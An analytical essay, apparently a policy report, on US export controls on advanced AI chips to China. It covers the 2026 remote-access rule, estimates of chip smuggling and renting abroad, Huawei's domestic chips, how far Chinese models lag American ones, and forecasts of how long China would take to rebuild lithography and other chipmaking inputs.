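The biggest retreat came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to export the H200 to China. Under the new policy, officials review applications case by case. The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20.

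Enforcement has also been uneven. Exporters were unsure whether Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a license. The requirement was two and a half years old before Commerce confirmed it in May 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Even then, data centers that had received chips without a license could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

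### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. BIS took the same position in 2014.

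The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to narrow this gap on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the license requirement still attaches to the chip, although some news reports describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data center that takes on such customers after it gets its chips needs a license too.

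The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

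A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the chips would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek's R1, and more than 40 years for a model that took 100 times as much compute. A company can't avoid the limit by spreading one training run over ten networked sites, because the threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centers that share work over a network. But it could serve customers from ten unconnected sites, each running its own copy of a model, so the rule should restrict training more than everyday use.

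Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". The US government can't switch off the chips already in Malaysia or Indonesia, but this penalty gives it leverage because most operators will want to buy newer ones. Qualifying shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have until December 21, 2026 to arrive.

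The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this license requirement as long as someone files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt from the remote-access restriction.

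Officials will judge applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, so the restriction could be close to a ban or fairly mild, depending on who decides. The rule's origin adds to the uncertainty, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the office that must enforce it.

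### Smuggling

A typical smuggling scheme starts with what looks like a legal sale. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers for a local data center, and some or all of them go on to China. Smugglers don't declare that last step, so estimates of the total vary widely. CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

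*No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), puts the figure far higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

Part of their evidence is public trade data. China's customs office records where a server was made, while Taiwan's office records where it goes next. So a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in Chinese data as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwanese data as an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a server with eight top AI chips.

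Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 gigawatts. The public data account for only about a fifth of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts, and licensed H200 servers might explain some of that fifth. The rest of the estimate depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Smuggling is clearly large, but the true total could easily be half or twice the estimate.

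The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Megaspeed legally rented computing power to Chinese companies, but American officials suspect it of also illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police checked the company's sites. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Commerce was late to restrict the sales.

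In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $45,000 a chip, that would buy about 267,000 chips, nearly twice CNAS's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Nobody has established how many of the chips from these deals went to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. He told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls,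 and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. His change of mind carries some weight because Nvidia has usually opposed tighter controls, but it doesn't show how many chips have been smuggled.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can rent chips more easily than it can smuggle them, and renting was legal until November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecom company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use them. That cluster has about seven times the computing power that now requires a license.

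Dean's rough figures for China at the end of 2024 are 14 percent of the world's compute used and 9 percent owned. If China's four largest technology companies owned nearly all the AI chips in the country, Chinese users got more than a third of their compute from abroad.

The rule has already disrupted this business. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled AI cloud business.

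These are effects on suppliers in the first two and a half weeks. Some of the lost business may have been unrelated to China, since the license requirement also affects the five countries' own companies. Chinese developers may also adapt. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's suggestion that they could train models in China and serve customers from abroad, which would fit a rule that restricts training more than serving.

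### Chips made in China

China's other option is to make its own chips, mostly the Ascend series, which Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures without EUV machines. That makes it harder for SMIC to get a high yield, the share of chips that work. A speck of dust or a misaligned pattern can ruin a chip, and a big chip is more likely to contain such a defect. If a wafer has 0.2 fatal defects per square centimeter, scattered at random, about 82 percent of one-square-centimeter phone chips will work, but only 26 percent of AI chips with an area of 6.65 square centimeters. Halving the defects would raise the phone chips' yield to 90 percent and nearly double the AI chips' yield, to 51 percent.

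The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's best AI chips had reached about 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei hoped to make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is about 80 percent as powerful as an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped four times that much computing capacity in a single quarter of 2026.

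Some of Huawei's chips also contained processors made in Taiwan. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processors for companies secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. A 910C contains two processors, so that was enough for about a million chips, more than SMIC could have made at the time. The November 2026 rule also makes such schemes harder. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless there is good reason to think otherwise. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has now narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in higher-risk countries.

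Memory is the other limit. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei bought large stocks abroad before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million chips. Once those run out, output depends on how quickly Chinese companies can learn to make the memory. Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory for its newer Ascend 950.

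Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

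Chinese chips are good enough for some important jobs, though. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial amount of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks and one faulty connection can stall them all. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Even if Huawei never solves the training problem, serving customers on Ascend chips frees DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training.

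### How far behind are China's models?

China's best models are close to America's. On December 3, 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models on many kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in October, but it measured only cybersecurity.

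The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference, since well-known benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Hacking into a network takes a long chain of decisions, and a model can't learn all of them as easily by imitating a rival's answers. The two lags were also measured at different times, and a single strong release can shorten a lag by months.

Neither measure was designed to compare countries. China's best closed models might be ahead of its open ones, and American companies have unreleased models. Raschka also put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Amazon has far better access to chips than Moonshot, so a lag among open-weight models depends on what companies choose to publish as well as on their compute.

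But how large a lag should we expect if the controls work? Suppose the effective compute behind the best models grows 12-fold a year, 4-fold from more chips and 3-fold from better methods. A developer with equally good methods but less compute will reach the leader's current position after

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

where R is the leader's advantage in compute and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. The last column of the table assumes faster growth, of 30-fold a year.

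| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1 | 2.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.7 months | 4.9 months |
| 7 to 1 | 9.4 months | 6.9 months |

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which would put China seven to nine months behind. That is not far from Epoch AI's estimate of China's lag in cybersecurity, although national totals are only a rough guide to how much compute one company can use for one model. Copying rivals' methods and distilling their models would shorten the lag.

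The controls explain only part of that lag. The 1.6 to 1 in the table is the 60 percent price increase that the AI Futures Project attributes to them. That increase would set Chinese companies back only about two months, less than the difference between Raschka's measure and Epoch AI's. Lower Chinese spending explains more of the lag. We should therefore see a lag of roughly a few months whether or not the controls are working, and people who cite the small gap as proof that the controls have failed expect too much of them.

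### What DeepSeek did and didn't show

Of DeepSeek's models, critics of the controls most often cite V3, from December 2024, and R1, from January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months and put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. R1 added reinforcement learning and matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

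V3 did show that good engineers could get around the H800's main handicap, its slow exchange of data with other chips. Only a few parts of the model work on any one word, and DeepSeek arranged them so that each word's data went to at most four servers. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage communication, which left fewer units for the model's calculations.

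DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run, not its earlier research and failed experiments. It also priced the chips as a two-month rental, which costs much less than buying a cluster. R1 was cheap because it started from V3 and because OpenAI had already shown that the idea worked.

V3 is poor evidence mainly because it hardly tested the controls. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules and could legally sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

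Because chips last for years, a ban on selling them takes time to work. By 2026, chips bought before late 2023 were a tiny part of the world's compute, so the ban's effects should have been much clearer. But that year Washington also opened the way to H200 sales and, if SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling boomed. China has never had to develop frontier AI for long without a large supply of American-designed chips.

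### Failed, leaked or limited?

The small gap between the best American and Chinese models is weak evidence that the controls failed, as the calculation above suggests, although people who think they failed cite it. Their case would be stronger if Chinese developers had kept pace using only chips made in China, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and others have gone to considerable trouble to rent or smuggle them.

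That demand supports the view that the controls leaked. Smuggling, renting and the processors TSMC made for Huawei probably gave Chinese developers a large part of their advanced compute. On this view, V3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can't show what China would achieve under a real ban. But a supporter of controls can't blame every disappointing result on leaks. Some leaks may be unavoidable when chips are small, valuable and go to thousands of buyers, and a chokepoint gives a country much less power if the country can't enforce it.

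A third possibility is that the controls limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. A country short of chips would probably reserve enough compute for its best model and cut back on other uses. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, roughly their percentage shares of the world's total, and each uses 5 to build a frontier model. The United States then has 67 left for customers and experiments and China has 5, a ratio of about 13 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 for total compute.

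This fits the evidence best. China has models within months of the frontier but only about a tenth of the world's compute, and its largest data centers are far smaller than America's. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to developers who used its models because its servers were short of capacity, though a sudden rush of customers could have caused the same shortage at any company. Open-weight releases partly get around the compute limit because users elsewhere can run Chinese models on their own chips. This spreads Chinese technology but doesn't give Moonshot or DeepSeek more compute for experiments.

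If AI agents do more of the world's work, the number a country can run will matter more, and so will this limit. But the controls cause only part of the limit, because lower Chinese spending also contributes to it.

Better data could settle much of this. A reliable count of the advanced chips in China would show how much the controls leaked, and a Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after sale, according to ABC News. Rental prices would also help, because if the controls are working, an H100 should cost much more to rent in China than in the United States, just as gallium costs more outside China. Chinese companies could also disclose how much compute they use for training, experiments and customers, though they have little reason to.

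The remote-access rule offers another test of chip controls. If China really did get over a third of its compute from abroad, losing all of it would add about two months to the lag calculated above. Models that start training after February 2027 should begin to appear later that year, and private tests that developers can't train for would give the fairest comparison. Two months would still be hard to detect, especially as American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time. A sharp fall in the number of customers Chinese companies can serve, or a rise in their prices, would be easier to see.

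## How long would each input take to rebuild?

Better enforcement might close many of the leaks in the chip controls, but it can't stop China from learning to make the chips itself. How long an American ban stays effective therefore depends on how long China takes to do that.

Rebuild time is different from delivery time. A data center developer may wait years for a gas turbine or a large transformer, but the factory that makes it already exists and will get to the order. A chipmaker that ASML is barred from supplying can't get the machines by waiting. Somebody has to create another ASML first, and probably another Zeiss to make its mirrors.

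### Subtracting the stock

A cutoff hurts only once existing stocks stop doing their job, so a simple rule gives the duration of a supplier's leverage:

duration of leverage = time to rebuild − time existing stocks keep working

A government that spends years threatening an embargo gives up part of its advantage, because customers can start rebuilding the input before the cutoff.

Gallium fits the rule well because factories use it up. American users had about nine weeks' supply at the end of 2025. If new plants needed 18 months to replace Chinese gallium, a complete cutoff would leave those users short for about 16 months. The United States uses 19 tons a year, so stockpiling another 25 tons would cover the shortage. That would cost about $46 million at the record price of April 2026, although such a large purchase would push the price up further.

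Chips are harder to fit into the rule, because an old chip still computes as fast as it ever did, but its owner falls behind as others add new ones. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that gets no new chips will have 40 percent of its former share after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. If it can stay competitive with a quarter of its former share, its old chips will be enough for 18 months. If a new supply takes ten years to build, the existing supplier then has leverage for the remaining eight and a half. But if the country only wants to keep running today's services, and its chips work for five years, the leverage starts after five years and lasts for another five.

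China has never received an EUV machine, so it has no stock to use while it develops its own. The leverage from EUV therefore lasts until China builds one.

### A forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) is the most detailed public forecast of how long China will take to build its own lithography machines. It covers when two kinds of Chinese machine will reach large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometer chips, and EUV machines for chips of 5 nanometers or less. Both of its methods assume that China will take about as long as ASML and its customers did.

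One way to estimate China's progress in lithography is to assume it will take as long as the existing industry did. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometer production with DUV in 2018, 30 years later. SMEE, long China's leading lithography company, dates from 2002, so at the same pace China would reach that point in 2032. Counting from the first DUV machines that ASML and SMEE sold, in 1991 and 2011, gives 2038. For EUV, 23 years passed between the founding of an American-led consortium in 1997 and TSMC's first 5-nanometer production in 2020. The project adds those 23 years to either 2015, when EUV became a goal of Chinese industrial policy, or 2021, when Huawei took on a central role, which gives 2038 or 2044.

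The other method is to compare China's machines with ASML's earlier ones. The project judged that in 2025 a DUV prototype from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to Huawei, was about where ASML had been in 2007. ASML took another eight years to sell a machine capable of making 7-nanometer chips, and TSMC was using such machines commercially after eleven. China's 2025 EUV prototype seemed comparable to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometer production.

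| Milestone for China | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometer immersion DUV | Age of the industry | 2032 | 2038 |
| 7-nanometer immersion DUV | Comparison of machines | 2033 | 2036 |
| 5-nanometer EUV | Age of the industry | 2038 | 2044 |
| 5-nanometer EUV | Comparison of machines | 2037 | 2039 |

The project concludes that forecasts should use the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as starting estimates, then adjust for the ways China differs from ASML.

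All of these dates are based on ASML's history. The ranges reflect doubt about where to start and stop counting, but the real uncertainty is wider because a second country could be much faster or slower than ASML. The dates are also sensitive to small changes in the comparison. The Financial Times likened Yuliangsheng's machine to an ASML model that the project dates to 2009, and counting from that year instead of 2007 would bring the DUV dates forward to between 2031 and 2034. ASML's pace also depended on when its customers wanted 7-nanometer chips, whereas China already wants them.

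The project gives several reasons why China might be faster. China knows which approaches worked, so it won't spend years making EUV light from xenon, as ASML did before switching to tin. It can take apart the ASML machines it already owns, hire people who worked on them, and steal designs. It also has plenty of money. The latest round of China's main chip fund has $48 billion, while ASML spent a little over €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026).

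The main reason to expect slower progress is that China's lithography companies have weaker partners than ASML has had. TSMC, Samsung and Intel invested in ASML and tested its machines in the world's best factories. Chinese chipmakers have less experience, and they have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. One Chinese executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. China's suppliers are also weak, with less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that DUV machines need, and one missing material or part can hold up an otherwise finished machine.

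### Chinese DUV machines reach the factories

Chinese chipmakers have since become more willing to try domestic machines. In July 2026, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, had begun mass producing immersion DUV machines. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five. Chipmakers may have little choice, because at least half the equipment for new factory capacity in China must now come from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

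"Mass production" here means about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML typically delivers about 130 immersion machines a year. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometer features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometers with repeated exposures, but nobody has published its speed or accuracy. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

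The machine also depends on foreign parts. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Many other important parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at suppliers. China can evidently assemble an immersion machine, but the Netherlands, Germany and Japan together could still stop it from doing so.

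Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March 2026 that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He thought it might make about 100 a year by then, but called this "a shot in the dark". If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027, its output would have to grow about 70 percent a year to reach 100 in 2030. That is possible if the lenses and other parts are available. Chipmakers would then need time to reach good yields at 7 nanometers, which looks more likely to happen in the first half of the 2030s than in 2038.

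### From EUV light to working chips

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype, which contains parts from older ASML machines, generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

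These dates are for a prototype and a first working chip, so they don't contradict a forecast of the late 2030s for large-scale production. A prototype shows that a team can produce and direct the light. To make a working chip, the team must also get the light source, mirrors, chemicals and moving parts to work together at least once. Large-scale production takes many machines that each print over a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, with few defects. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercial chips.

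The forecasters mostly agree once their terms match. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many, and says ASML took another five to seven years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Adding that to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037, slightly earlier than the AI Futures Project's estimate of 2037 to 2039, which it reached by comparing machines.

Some experts are more skeptical. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* that a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume manufacturing within ten years is unlikely. He also told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed out that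 state-backed projects have to show results. That is a good reason to distrust public announcements, but less reason to distrust the report on Shenzhen, because China had tried to keep the work there secret.

The light source gives the clearest measure of the remaining gap, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. In 2018 ASML's 250-watt source allowed 125 wafers an hour, and its production sources now deliver about 600 watts. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a source with a little over 15 watts in October 2026 and hoped to commercialize it in three to five years. If wafer output rose in proportion to power, a 100-watt source would allow about 50 wafers an hour and a 15-watt source seven or eight. The real gap could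 be larger or smaller, because Langdao doesn't state where it measured the light, and mirrors absorb much of it on the way to the wafer.

A third team, under the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, turns 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light. Commercial use requires about 5.5 percent, so Lin's team would need a laser 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same amount of light. The team thinks its design could in theory reach 6 percent, according to Asia Times. The Harbin team's method, which adds an electric discharge, may be harder to scale up. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* notes that only one EUV machine with this kind of source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research center imec in 2011.

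More light wouldn't be enough, either. Reuters' sources said the prototype lags mainly because the researchers can't get optics like Zeiss's, and Zeiss needs months to make each mirror.

### Factories outside Taiwan

A company that can buy the machines still has to build a factory for them. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and had started construction by mid-2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip maker TSMC has begun construction at its Arizona factory site*. The City of Phoenix reports that the plant has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

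PhoneArena's *TSMC will be producing cutting-edge chips in the U.S.* reports that TSMC expects its later American plants to take two years or less. Its second American plant has taken longer. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building the plant and planned to begin production there in 2026. A NIST page later gave the date as 2028. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC said production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after it announced the start of construction.

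Factories can go up much faster. TrendForce cites a CSET study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. The American average was 736 days and China's was 701. But the sample includes many simpler factories, and the averages leave out design and permits. With those included, one builder estimates in Semiconductor Digest that a plant takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. The same builder's example from Taiwan took about 20.

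Arizona is a favorable case, because TSMC brought its own methods and engineers and could buy from ASML. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* observes that most of the few companies able to run such a factory are based outside the United States, so Washington has to persuade them to come. Even when TSMC has finished all the Arizona plants it has announced, they will have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometers and below. If a war closed the Taiwanese plants before then, every other chipmaker would want EUV machines at once, and ASML could not build them all quickly. Replacing most of the lost output could easily take five to ten years.

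### Memory, metals and people

China's progress in ordinary memory suggests that it could rebuild high-bandwidth memory sooner than lithography. According to a projection in Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company CXMT will have grown from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to about 350,000 by the end of 2026, without EUV machines. But the same area of silicon yields only a quarter to a third as much memory when used for high-bandwidth stacks. Stacking also lowers yield. If one bad layer ruins a stack and each layer has a 98 percent chance of surviving the process, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks will work. At 95 percent per layer, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks and 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks will work. CXMT's growth also depends on immersion DUV machines, so an effective ban on those would slow China's production of memory as well as processors.

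Gallium and germanium should be quicker, since existing refineries and smelters only need extra equipment. The American-funded gallium projects will, at best, reach full capacity nearly four years after China's first controls, but much of that time passed before anyone paid for them. A country that already has the money would probably need one to three years.

Rare earths take longer because they are difficult to separate. MP Materials took over the idle Mountain Pass mine in California in 2017 and was separating neodymium and praseodymium there by late 2023. Magnet factories are quicker to set up. MP Materials started building one in Texas in 2022 and had made trial magnets by January 2025. Heavy rare earths are further behind. The Australian company Lynas separated its first dysprosium, at its plant in Malaysia, only in May 2025.

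Training researchers can take longer still, because someone fresh from a five-year doctorate hasn't yet handled a large training run. China's research workforce grew quickly after 2019, but it drew on universities the country had spent decades building. A country without such universities would probably need 15 years or more.

The table below assumes a complete cutoff at the end of 2026, but that work already under way continues. The ranges are rough judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

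| Input | Who would rebuild it | Time to rebuild | Main basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | China | 9–18 years | ASML's history, Chinese prototype | Medium that it exceeds 8 years, low on the date |
| Immersion DUV machines for 7 nanometers | China | 4–12 years | ASML's history, first deliveries in 2026 | Medium |
| One leading-edge chip factory | TSMC, outside Taiwan | 3–5 years | Arizona | High |
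| Most of Taiwan's leading-edge output | United States and allies | 5–10 years | Arizona, limited supply of EUV machines | Low |
| High-bandwidth memory | China | 2–5 years | CXMT's growth in ordinary memory | Low |
| Rare-earth separation and magnets | United States and allies | 3–7 years | Mountain Pass, Texas, Malaysia | Medium |
| Gallium and germanium | United States and allies | 1–3 years | Projects under construction | Medium |
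| Power for a large data center | Any developer | 1–5 years | On-site power, waits for grid equipment | Medium |
| Research workforce | Country with strong universities | 5–10 years | Length of training, China's growth | Medium |
| Algorithms | A capable rival | 4–12 months | Catch-up times of open-weight models | Medium |
| Public text | Any developer | Under a year | Anyone can collect it | High |
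| Data from experiments | A rival without access | 1 year to decades | Protein structures behind AlphaFold | Low |

### What could shorten the wait

Hiring people who know the technology seems to shorten a rebuild more than extra money does. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen team could hardly have reverse-engineered ASML's machines without former ASML employees. China offered such recruits signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, which is small for a program of this size. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from old machines while a camera films each desk, so that the steps can become instructions. But the experts know how older machines worked, and solving the remaining problems, such as keeping thousands of parts reliable for months, takes repeated trials in a real factory.

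China has caught up faster in other chipmaking equipment. Domestic suppliers won 35 percent of Chinese factories' equipment spending in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. Their share passed 40 percent in etching and deposition but was only 18 percent in lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. China is therefore likely to stop depending on American etching and deposition machines well before it stops depending on ASML's lithography machines. That would weaken the foreign direct product rule, which relies on chipmakers' need for American equipment.

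AI could speed all of this up. The AI Futures Project expects it to help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine and to replace some experiments with simulations. But physical tests limit how much time AI could save. Suppose the remaining work would take 12 years, with 40 percent of that time spent on design and software and the rest on building and testing. If AI made the design and software work ten times as fast, and the two kinds of work could not overlap, the total would fall to 7.7 years. Even if design and software took no time, the rest would still take 7.2 years. Much larger savings would need AI that runs laboratories or makes most tests unnecessary.

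ASML can use AI too, and it keeps improving its machines. If China built a machine in 2037 that matched ASML's 2020 machines, it would no longer depend on ASML for 5-nanometer chips, but the best chips would by then need a better machine.

Whether ten years is a long time depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Patel expects the United States to take a clear lead if its enormous investment in data centers pays off quickly, and China to outproduce it eventually if the payoff takes longer. An EUV monopoly that lasts until 2037 would outlast a contest that ends in 2030, but would have little effect on the outcome if the contest continues until 2045.

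### When older machines are good enough

A supplier has little leverage if its customers can manage with older technology, even if its product would take a long time to rebuild. SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips for Huawei without EUV, by exposing the same layer several times on ASML's DUV machines. ASML's best immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine can finish that layer on about 82 wafers an hour, two-thirds the rate of ASML's 2018 EUV machine.

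On speed alone, DUV is a tolerable substitute for EUV. Most of the penalty comes from the extra etching and coating between exposures, and from small alignment errors that ruin more chips. An industry official quoted in The Star says "the economics simply don't work", but a government that wants chips for strategic reasons can pay for the waste. So the EUV ban raises the cost of China's chips and limits their quality, while the supply of DUV machines limits how many chips it can make. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

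Those machines need regular service and spare parts. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress since April 2026, would bar sales of immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and bar anyone from servicing the ones they have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. Suppose China needs eight more years to build its own machines. If its ASML machines run for another ten years with proper service, a ban on new sales stops its production from growing but gives no leverage over what it makes today. If they would last only three years without service, the bill would leave China without working machines for five years. Chinese factories are already preparing with independent engineers and gray-market parts, which could shorten that gap.

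### Evidence that would change the estimates

For DUV, the most informative news would be the yields and speeds SMIC or CXMT achieved when making production wafers on an Aishengna machine. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 would support a date before 2033, especially if the lenses were Chinese. If deliveries stay near five, or the machines are never used outside testing, the AI Futures Project's later dates would look more plausible.

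A working chip from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028 would bring the EUV estimates forward, though probably by only a few years. A Chinese light source that held 250 watts for months inside a complete machine would matter more, as would Chinese mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Another announcement of a light source alone should change the estimates very little.

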